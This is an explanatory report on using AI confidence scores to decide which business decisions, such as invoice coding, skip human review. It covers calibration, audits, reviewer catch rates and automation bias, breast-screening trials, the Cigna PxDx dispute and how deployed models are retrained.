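The three scores with the lowest calibration error allowed almost no automation. Self-reported confidence looked well calibrated because its values clustered near 81%, the share of answers that were correct. No threshold on self-reported confidence reached even 90% accuracy, and a threshold of 0.5 accepted 91% of the wrong answers.

The confidence score that worked best for automation looked badly calibrated because its values were too low. A threshold of 0.53 was enough for 95% accuracy, so a firm that set the threshold at 0.95, expecting 95% accuracy, would have sent far more answers to human review than necessary. Platt scaling corrected this without changing the AUC. After Alves and Vermeersch rescaled every score, all calibration errors were 0.02 or less, and the scores differed mainly in discrimination.

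AUC can also mislead. The typed-decision model covered 57% of the answers at 90% accuracy but only 0.2% at 95%, a drop that its AUC does not show. AUC takes in every threshold, while coverage at a strict accuracy target depends only on the highest-scoring answers, so a few confident errors can reduce it sharply. The most useful number for a firm is therefore coverage at its own accuracy target, measured on its own documents.

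The study has limits beyond its small model and its reliance on one collection of reading questions. On the TruthfulQA questions alone, the judge had an AUC of 0.66 and the best predictor had 0.62, a gap too small to show which is better with only 164 answers. The paper is a preprint by employees of Egen AI, a consulting company that sells AI services and paid for the work, and the code isn't public. The finding that calibration is not enough depends little on this data because it follows from the arithmetic, but the ranking of the methods needs testing elsewhere.

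### Do larger models report their confidence better?

A small model may simply be poor at judging itself. Larger models do better, but not consistently.

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested seven models on marking students' short answers. The models' self-reported confidence was the best calibrated score, ahead of token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers, and the paper recommends using it to decide what to automate. But even in the best runs, only about 11–20% of the marks could take effect without review at a 5% error rate, which is too few to save most firms much work.

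*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives Brier scores for a range of commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.76 would have produced a Brier score of 0.182, so the model's confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, answered 55% correctly and had a Brier score of 0.367, worse than the 0.247 that a constant confidence of 0.55 would have produced.

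The usefulness of a confidence score depends as much on the task as on the model. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Claude Sonnet 4.6's self-reported confidence had an AUC of 0.94 on one set of tasks and 0.70 on another. On the second set, Qwen3.5 397B had an AUC of 0.58, almost the same as Gemma 2 2B, although Qwen has about 200 times as many parameters.

Questions about tables are closer to invoice work. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models and found that only Gemini 2.5 Flash had self-reported confidence much better than guessing (AUC 0.81). When the model instead judged in a second step whether its answer was true, the AUC fell to 0.51. The paper advises against using either method to decide when a model should withhold an answer in high-stakes work.

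Newer models still give very high scores to wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. These scores averaged about 98, but only about 82% of the answers were correct. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its scores more widely, and they were closer to the actual share of correct answers.

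*Beveridge* (2026), a preprint from developers of typed-decision models, shows why such clustering prevents automation. Each of five general-purpose language models gave its top confidence score to between 23% and 67% of its answers. A threshold must accept or reject all of a model's top-scoring answers together. For every model, fewer than 95% of these answers were correct, so none could automate any decisions at a 95% accuracy target. The developers were comparing these models with their own product, but a buyer can check for the same problem in minutes by counting how many outputs share the top score.

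### When the cases change

A calibration test describes only the mix of cases it was run on. Suppose the April renumbering of cost accounts, the earlier example of drift, makes the model's coding wrong on 400 of the 8,000 invoices that vendor B scores at 0.99, but their scores stay the same. Counting the 1% of the rest that would be wrong anyway, about 476 of the 8,000 are wrong, so a score of 0.99 now means a 94% chance of being correct.

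Unfamiliar inputs cause similar problems. On the six unfamiliar collections, with the threshold fixed at 0.5, the coverage of Alves and Vermeersch's best predictor fell. The accuracy of its accepted answers also fell, from 95% to an average of 88%, ranging from 75% on a collection called DROP to 94% on another. Its ranking worsened less, with the AUC falling from 0.88 to 0.83. A firm facing unfamiliar inputs should use newly checked cases to choose a new threshold.

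*Beveridge* reports a similar failure in one of its own models. On customer-support requests, which the model was not trained on, 98.8% of the answers scored 0.8 or more, but only 88.3% of those were correct. Discrimination can fail too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a sepsis warning system already used in hospitals that had an AUC of only 0.63 when independent researchers tested it.

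A software update can change what a score means even if the cases stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial product that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Among cancers found by screening, the older version gave 87.1% a score of 10 and the newer one 93.5%. The newer version is better at flagging these cancers, but a clinic that updates the software has to recheck its threshold.

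### Unequal error rates under one threshold

Even a score that is calibrated for every group can lead to unequal treatment. Suppose a lender's software gives each applicant a default risk of either 0.8 or 0.2, then refuses those with 0.8 and accepts those with 0.2. Two groups have 1,200 applicants each. In the first, 600 score 0.8 and 600 score 0.2, so half the group would default. In the second, 200 score 0.8 and 1,000 score 0.2, so 30% would default.

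| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 600 | 200 |
| Share of refused applicants who would have defaulted | 80% | 80% |
| Applicants who would have repaid | 600 | 840 |
| Of these, wrongly refused | 120 (20%) | 40 (4.8%) |
| Defaulters wrongly accepted | 120 of 600 (20%) | 200 of 360 (56%) |

The score is right about both groups and the lender applies the same rule to everyone, but a reliable applicant in the first group is about four times as likely to be refused. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation of 20,000 people, with the same default rates as this example, in which the pattern appeared at every shared threshold. It also explains that when the groups' underlying rates differ, no imperfect classifier can make refusals equally accurate in both groups and also equalise both kinds of error.

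A lender can equalise one error rate across groups by giving each group its own threshold, but it then treats people with the same score differently. The same source reports that such adjustments usually have little downside in criminal-justice, education and housing programmes. It also argues that the error to equalise depends on the decision. Missed cases may matter most for a medical test that leads to a second look, while wrongly holding people may matter most in detention decisions. By the same reasoning, an insurer that refuses claims automatically should compare how often it refuses valid claims across groups.

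Thresholds also make people in some groups wait for review more often than others. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores as the usual way to reach a target coverage. This fixes the overall share of cases that go to review, but not the share in each group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that models have less data on small groups and so give them lower confidence scores, which sends their cases to review most often.

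Review doesn't necessarily make up for this with better decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites earlier research in which models that answered only when confident had wider accuracy gaps between groups. Accuracy could even fall for the group that was already worst off. This can happen when a model is confidently wrong about a group, because the threshold then removes low-confidence correct answers and keeps high-confidence errors. A firm will see this only if it measures the error rate of automated decisions separately for each group.

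### Auditing the cases nobody reviews

The firm can learn little from reviewers' corrections about errors above the threshold, so it also needs a random audit. Each month, it picks a random sample of the unreviewed invoices and has someone determine the right values from the original page.

About 300 checks without an error are enough to rule out an error rate above 1% at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct invoices in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. As a rule of thumb, an error-free sample of n cases rules out error rates above 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

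| Errors found in 300 cases | Error rate in the sample | Highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

With vendor B's score, 1% of the 8,000 unreviewed invoices are wrong, so an audit of 300 will find three errors on average. Finding three doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below 1%. Combining several months of audits gives a narrower range for the rate, as long as the process hasn't changed.

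At 45 seconds each, 300 checks take under four hours a month. A careful audit takes longer, but the care is needed because auditors miss errors too. If they catch only 80% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 rules out error rates above about 1.25%, not 1%. Recording the values before seeing the model's answer helps auditors catch more errors.

A random audit is good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. If the model misreads the date on all 400 monthly invoices from one supplier, and all of them pass the threshold, a sample of 300 will include about 15. If the supplier sends only eight invoices a month, the audit will miss all of them about three times in four. A firm can check more invoices from new suppliers or for large amounts, but it must then weight the results to correct for the extra sampling when it estimates the overall error rate. To rule out a 1% error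 rate separately for each of ten groups, it needs about 300 error-free cases from each, or 3,000 in all.

The audit also provides the high-scoring examples that the firm needs for recalibration. Alves and Vermeersch recommend regular human checks of some high-confidence answers, both to detect drift and to collect data for retraining. The firm should spread these checks over the month, because with a single monthly batch, a fault that began just after the check would go unnoticed until the next one.

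### A field test in breast screening

The best field evidence on using scores to assign human review comes from medicine. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored mammograms, and the score determined how many radiologists read each one. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the country's standard reading by two radiologists without AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes software that gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1–9, and two read those scored 10. The developers had set the scale so that each score covered about a tenth of the examinations. A score of 10 therefore placed an examination in roughly the riskiest tenth but did not give a probability of cancer, so the routing depended on discrimination. The radiologists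 could see the scores. For examinations scored 8 or above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas once they had read the images without them.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings with AI (61,248 against 109,692) and still found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0). Some or all of the increase in detection may be due to the software's marks and visible scores, which the trial introduced together with the new routing.

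The main test was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
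| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial had set a limit of 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This is within the limit, but it doesn't prove that the new arrangement reduces interval cancers. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer.

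Every examination in MASAI had at least one human reader, so the trial supports reducing human review but not eliminating it. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If nobody had read the examinations scored 1–9, screening would have missed roughly one in ten of the cancers that radiologists find. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cautions that the evidence for higher detection comes from one randomised trial in one country with one AI system, and advises each screening programme to test the software locally. For an accounts department, MASAI is evidence that a well-tested score can direct human attention, but it gives no basis for choosing a threshold for invoices.

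In a Spanish study, radiologists did not read examinations that the software classed as low-risk. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that they read only about a third of the examinations. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, the workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. The share of women called back for further tests rose by 14.8%, and the study could not show that this increase stayed within its limit. The detection rate counts only the cancers that screening finds, so researchers need to follow up interval cancers, as MASAI did, to learn how many the software wrongly cleared.

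## How many of the errors sent to them do reviewers catch?

How much a confidence threshold helps depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. In the invoice example, 420 wrong invoices reach reviewers each month and another 80 skip review. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors sent to them, they miss 84, which leaves 164 wrong invoices in total. With the same software, threshold and hours, a catch rate of 50% means they miss 210, which leaves 290.

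Planners often have to assume a catch rate because they have nothing better. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment errors in the US food-aid programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that software flags, and also tests other rates. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target at a catch rate of 60%, and 21 did at 100%. When staff also reviewed unflagged cases in the ordinary way, 24 reached it at 60% and 27 at 100%. In this model, when a reviewer misses a flagged error, the payment stays wrong and the agency has still spent staff time on the review.

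### What experiments have measured

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment that closely resembles invoice review. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through the crowdworking site Prolific to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. Participants saw the table, the figure and the rules for a valid answer on one screen, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, modelling the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in the same task. Each person checked ten figures, and the results cover the last seven, of which four were wrong.

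The table gives the share of errors that participants noticed. Its last two columns apply each rate to the invoice firm, as if all 420 flagged errors were of that kind.

| Kind of error | Share noticed | Errors that survive review | Errors left in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip in the digits | 82% | 76 | 156 |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% | 97 | 177 |
| A figure that breaks the rules of the task | 31% | 290 | 370 |

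People are good at comparing two numbers and much worse at noticing that a correctly copied number is the wrong one to use. Although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, more than two thirds of participants accepted the figure that broke them. A wrong digit on an invoice is easier to catch than a cost booked to an account that the finance department retired in April, because the reviewer has to know about the change to notice the second error.

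Half of the participants did not have to supply the right figure, so the experiment measured how often people noticed an error, and the share they could have corrected may be lower. The participants were also crowdworkers rather than trained clerks, but their pace was realistic. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, close to the 45 seconds that reviewers need in Gosmar and Zenezini's invoice pipeline.

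Review did help in this experiment. Participants were right on about 67% of the figures, while someone who accepted every figure would have been right on three of the seven, or 43%. Human corrections also raised the accuracy of Gosmar and Zenezini's pipeline from 92.5% to 98.5%, so reviewers removed about 80% of the errors if they added none. That result comes from a vendor's employee and is based on 100 documents.

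Trained professionals can do worse than the crowdworkers. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with a suggested rating from an AI that was deliberately wrong in 12 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right, but in only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. At the rates for wrong suggestions, the invoice firm would have 417 errors left with inexperienced reviewers and 309 with very experienced ones. Rating a mammogram involves more judgement than reading an invoice, so the figures are better evidence of the value of experience than of how many errors an accounts department would catch.

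Other studies report rates below 10% for automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. Those rates are not comparable with catch rates because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%, which the paper reports as a bias rate of about 7%. A catch rate would divide by the number of assessments in which the advice was wrong, which is smaller than 560, so a vendor would be wrong to cite the 7% as evidence that reviewers caught 93% of errors.

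In the same study, correct advice led experts to fix 29 wrong judgements, but overall the advice left them with nine fewer correct judgements than they had reached alone. Experts using the AI therefore did worse than the better of expert or AI alone. Chance could explain a gap this small, but the AI did not improve these experts' results on that question. *Source-Dependent Deference* also cites older research in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without it.

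### When reviewers add errors

Reviewers can also reject correct outputs. In one of Beck and colleagues' tables, the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of participants accepted it. They could only tell it was right if they knew the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The experiment tested only how people respond to wrong advice they can see, not whether they notice a problem when the software raises no warning.

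This matters for the invoice firm because 1,580 of the 2,000 flagged invoices are correct. If reviewers wrongly change 5% of those, they create 79 new errors, about as many as pass above the threshold. At a catch rate of 80%, reviewers of the flagged invoices could wrongly change up to 21% of the correct ones without adding more errors than they remove. If they checked all 10,000 invoices, the limit would be about 4%. For the 8,000 high-scoring invoices alone, it would be 0.8%, which even careful clerks might exceed. Review works best on cases where the model is weak, which are the ones a good threshold flags.

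### Why reviewers miss errors

Some of the difference lies in the reviewers. Beck and colleagues asked 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the experiment. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The participants who were not asked performed much like those who liked AI, so a firm that recruits reviewers without asking about their attitudes probably gets people who lean towards accepting the AI's output.

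The effort needed to correct a figure also affects how many errors reviewers catch. Half of the participants had to type the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. These effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the extra typing and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. More than half of the figures in that experiment were wrong. In most invoice software, accepting a value takes one click and correcting it takes several, so reviewers using it are in a similar position to the participants who had to type corrections.

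The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, gives two further reasons why people follow wrong advice: they overlook signs of an error, or they think the system's judgement is better than their own. It adds that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

A run of correct outputs gives reviewers reason to expect another. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which overreliance grew after an algorithm had performed well. At 45 seconds per invoice, a clerk in the example encounters an error about every four minutes in the flagged queue. That would be every 15 minutes if the firm reviewed everything, and every 75 minutes among the high-scoring invoices alone. Errors were far more common in the experiments above, where four in seven figures given to the crowdworkers were wrong, as were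 12 in 40 suggestions given to the radiologists. Catch rates in a live queue could therefore be lower, and they may fall further as the model improves.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts abandoned correct judgements about as often with a time limit as without one, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. A firm that only counts missed errors would not notice this, even though a $9,000 payment error costs more than a $90 one.

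Often the reviewer lacks the information needed to catch an error. An invoice may show a correct total and a plausible bank account, while the evidence that the account belongs to a fraudster is in a supplier register that the review screen does not display. Even an attentive reviewer cannot catch this from the screen alone. The 31% in Beck and colleagues' table is a milder case, since the rules were on the screen but people had to work out how they applied.

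A reviewer also needs a reason to disagree and permission to do so. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at studies of AI systems that explain their outputs. Nine found automation bias and four did not. In all four of those studies, experts did a task from their own field. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer, and the studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker bias. The survey concludes that many participants may have had no incentive to check properly. That is plausible, but the studies also differed in other ways, and accuracy did not meaningfully improve when Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the most accurate 10%. However, the bonus was small, and most participants could not expect to win it.

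Management sets many of these conditions. *Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS combat system and finds that training and procedures can build automation bias into an organisation or reduce it. According to the summary, mishaps remain possible even after a serious effort, especially when people are under stress.

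Over a longer period, reviewers may lose the skill they need to disagree with the model. Ten years of coding invoices by hand teaches a clerk which account a repair belongs to, but only approving a model's suggestions may not. There is little direct evidence on this. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people did better with AI at first but were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone, which concerns motivation more than ability. Inexperienced radiologists caught fewer errors than very experienced ones, so if automation removes the routine work from which clerks used to learn, a firm's catch rate could fall even if its software doesn't change.

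### Cigna's one-second reviews

Firms rarely publish catch rates, and researchers have not supplied the missing figures. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of controls on machine learning in live use, including human oversight. Many of the studies proposed a design or built a prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic conditions. Most of what is known about review inside firms comes from records of how fast reviewers work and how much they approve.

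The US health insurer Cigna is a disputed example. In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. According to company documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours, compared with 3,750 hours at the invoice pipeline's 45 seconds each.

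Cigna's PxDx software (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks each treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which the company covers it. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed refusals to pay in batches without opening a patient's file. One said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. The doctors also received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared such cases. If this account is right, they had neither the information to find errors nor any encouragement to look for them. Maryland's insurance regulator told the reporters that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law.

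Cigna rejects this description. In its public reply, it says that PxDx matches codes and uses no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. The company applies it to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims it checks automatically, and says its doctors have no incentive to refuse the rest. According to Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company also says that a doctor reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides state their case, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says doctors could work efficiently because they relied on published coverage policies.

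If PxDx only looks up codes in a list, it is not intelligent automation as defined here, and its refusals have no confidence scores. The human review is still comparable, because a doctor who signs a batch of refusals has the same task whether a list or a model produced them.

Nobody outside the company can calculate the doctors' catch rate. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the refusals customers appealed were overturned. This figure doesn't establish the error rate for all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed on information the first reviewer never had. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only 5% of customers to appeal. If both percentages held for the 300,000 refusals, customers would have appealed 15,000 and won about 12,000, and nobody would have reviewed the other 285,000 again.

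The lawsuit has not settled the facts. Policyholders sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim, for the unpaid benefits, and half of the named plaintiffs. He let the others continue with claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interest and broke California's unfair competition law. Another plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving two. On 24 August the parties were still taking testimony. In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October to argue that they may sue on behalf of everyone affected, with the last reply due in March 2027. The trial is currently scheduled for the end of November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

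### A software company whose output outgrew its reviewers

The best record of review under a growing load comes from software development, where every change is logged. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

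The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then developers were submitting 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, and AI had written most of them. There were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
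| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers did about as much close reading as before, but it covered a smaller share of a much larger number of changes. Bartolucci and Vivo's queueing model predicted much the same response.

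A good change may need no comment, so a silent approval doesn't prove that the review was careless. The study found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that both measures miss many defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They did not measure how many errors reviewers caught, so the study can't show whether the catch rate fell or the added AI review made up for it.

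The company is also unusual because it put no limit on spending for AI tools, had many new code repositories, and puts its code through automatic tests that invoices don't go through. However, its headline figure counted finished changes without recording who had looked at them, and an accounts department that reports only the number of invoices processed would have the same weakness.

### Which remedies work?

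Explanations are often suggested, but the evidence for them is weak. The survey of explainable AI found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected, so giving reasons does not reliably prevent it. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct. For invoices, showing the clerk where on the page the model read the value is probably more useful than a paragraph of reasons, because the clerk can check it at a glance. This would help with digit errors but do little for rule errors, where the clerk needs to see the rule or the supplier record.

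Asking reviewers to judge before they see the model's answer should stop that answer from steering them, because it gives them a judgement of their own to defend, but the evidence for this is partial. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, radiologists read the images before seeing the software's marks, but the trial changed too many other things to show whether this helped. The pathology experts also made their own estimates first, and they still abandoned 38 correct judgements after seeing wrong advice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking among the possible remedies, which is consistent with asking reviewers to judge first.

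Judging first could raise the monthly work on 2,000 flagged invoices from 25 hours to about 67, since, according to Gosmar and Zenezini, processing an invoice entirely by hand takes about 120 seconds. If it lifted the catch rate from 50% to 80%, it would prevent $12,600 of errors a month, far more than the cost of the extra 42 hours of clerks' time. Nobody knows whether the gain would be that large. A firm can test it with little extra work by hiding only the total and the bank account until the reviewer has typed them. This would also give clerks regular practice in reading invoices for themselves.

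A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers miss different errors. Suppose each catches half of the errors, independently of the other. Together they catch 75%, and the errors left in the example fall from 290 to 185. The second review costs $4,000 and prevents $10,500 of loss. If both reviewers miss the same errors, the firm spends the $4,000 and prevents no additional loss.

Showing both readers the model's answer makes the second outcome more likely. Beck and colleagues note that agreement between people who have seen the same suggestion can overstate the quality of their work, because the suggestion influenced them all. Showing the second reader the first reader's decision may be just as harmful. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy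 whichever label it had. The second reader should therefore see only the page at first. As in MASAI, a firm can reserve second readers for the riskiest cases.

There are good reasons to limit reviewers' workloads, but little direct testing of such limits. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how closely, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review. They drew these lessons from one company, which had not tried them. As the pathology result suggests, extra time may not make people resist wrong advice more often. Time spent is also a poor sign of care. Beck and colleagues' participants spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether or not they judged it correctly, and about the same on wrong figures as on right ones. Limits are most useful for preventing extremely fast review. A reviewer cannot read the page in 1.2 seconds, so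 a firm could set a minimum review time, discount any approval made faster, and hold the invoices that reviewers cannot get to that day.

A firm can also choose and train its reviewers. CSET recommends qualification standards so that people understand what a system can and cannot do. The results on attitudes suggest that a firm should avoid a team made up entirely of enthusiasts, but selecting only sceptics would raise the number of spoiled invoices. The attitude scores also came from a survey with no consequences for the respondents, who might answer differently in a job interview.

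Firms might keep reviewers alert by planting errors, which means slipping deliberately wrong invoices into the queue, but the closest evidence is discouraging. Half of Beck and colleagues' participants began with three wrong figures, and they caught no more errors afterwards than those whose first three were right. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour, so the question is open. Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed might work better than planting errors without telling them, but Beck and colleagues did not test that.

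The stronger reason to plant errors is to measure the catch rate. If reviewers find 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. For the invoice firm, that means between 122 and 223 errors left each month. If reviewers find 160 of 200, the interval narrows to about 74–85%, for two and a half hours of reviewing time. The firm has to remove any planted invoice that reviewers miss before it is paid. It also has to choose the errors well, because a test made up of digit slips might show a catch rate of 82% for a team that would notice only 31% of the invoices that break a rule. Real errors from past audits of unreviewed invoices make better test material than invented ones, because they include the kinds of error that the model makes with high confidence.

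## How does a deployed model learn from new cases?

Most deployed models do not learn while in use. A model that codes invoices stays the same until a new version, trained on cases that arrived in the meantime, replaces it. People use "self-learning" to describe several ways of producing the new version, and also to describe systems in which the model never changes.

### Four meanings of "self-learning"

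- In online learning, the model changes after every case or every small batch of cases.
- With automatic release, software retrains the model on a schedule or after some trigger, and the new version goes live by itself.
- With sign-off, the retraining works the same way, but the new version waits until a named person approves it.
- With threshold adjustment, the model stays fixed and only the confidence threshold moves.

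Only online learning and automatic release are self-learning as defined earlier, because neither requires sign-off. According to C3 AI's *Best Practices in Ongoing Operations*, a software vendor's guide, retraining at regular intervals is more common than continuous retraining. New data, new labels or a fall in accuracy can also trigger retraining.

Suppose again that the finance department renumbers its cost accounts in April. An online model starts to change with a clerk's first correction, but it learns from a clerk's first mistake just as quickly. With automatic release, the model uses the old numbers until the next retraining, perhaps at the weekend. With sign-off, the retrained model also has to wait for the approver, who may be away. If only the threshold can change, the model never learns the new numbers. A higher threshold sends the affected invoices to clerks, who have to code them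 by hand for as long as the firm keeps that model.

Some systems combine these arrangements. CARE, the research system described earlier, leaves the original AI unchanged but updates the threshold and a second model that corrects the AI's answers. Gosmar and Zenezini's pipeline rewrites the language model's instructions, and an AI agent's stored notes can have a similar effect. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor what can change the system's outputs, because the outputs may change even if the model isn't retrained.

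### The update cycle

A careful update has eight steps, but online learning leaves no time for most of them because the model changes before the next invoice arrives.

| Step | What a machine can check | What a person could approve |
|---|---|---|
| Collect cases | Duplicates, missing values, a changed mix of suppliers | Which cases to use |
| Label them | Sums, and whether two labels for one invoice agree | The right values and the rules behind them |
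| Train | Whether the run finished and used the newest data | The training set and any change of method |
| Run release tests | Accuracy on each field against a set limit | A small loss on one field in return for a gain on another |
| Run beside the old version | Where the two versions disagree | Which version is right in those cases |
| Release to a small share | Error and review rates against the old version's | A wider release |
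| Release fully | Whether the live version is the one that passed the tests | That particular version (sign-off) |
| Roll back | Whether a limit has been crossed | What to do about cases already handled |

A correction that is good enough for paying an invoice can be a poor training example. UiPath's *The Auto-Fine-tuning Loop (Public Preview)*, a manual page from a large RPA vendor, describes a ten-page invoice with its number on every page. The reviewer marks the number only on the first page, so the training data lack 90% of the correct labels. UiPath therefore recommends using such corrections to maintain a model and advises against using them to build one.

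UiPath also advises training on old and new examples together, because training on one set and then on another gives much worse results. After the April renumbering, though, the old examples contain the old account numbers. Software can't detect that they are out of date without information about the change, so a person has to relabel or remove them. If the weekly export of new documents runs late, UiPath's training run uses the previous export, and the model may be trained on the same data as the week before.

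Release tests are necessary because retraining can make a model worse. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) make this point about clinical models, which need updates when their training data becomes outdated, but the updates can introduce new faults. Software can enforce these tests automatically. Nirujan and colleagues describe pipelines that block an updated model if it misses a safety limit or if the records don't show where it came from.

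Average accuracy is a weak test of a new version. If an invoice has ten fields, and a new version gains five percentage points on product descriptions but loses one on bank account numbers, its average accuracy rises by 0.4 points, but most firms would not want it. A fixed test set makes versions comparable, but after April a version would fail it for using the new account numbers, so the firm also needs recently checked invoices.

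Next, the new version can run in shadow mode, where both versions process every invoice but only the old version's answers are used. If they disagree on 300 of the 10,000 invoices, a person can check those 300 to see which version was right. This is efficient, but it can't reveal errors that both versions make. It also can't show how the new version will affect later training data, because nobody acts on that version's answers yet. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) make this point about silent trials in hospitals.

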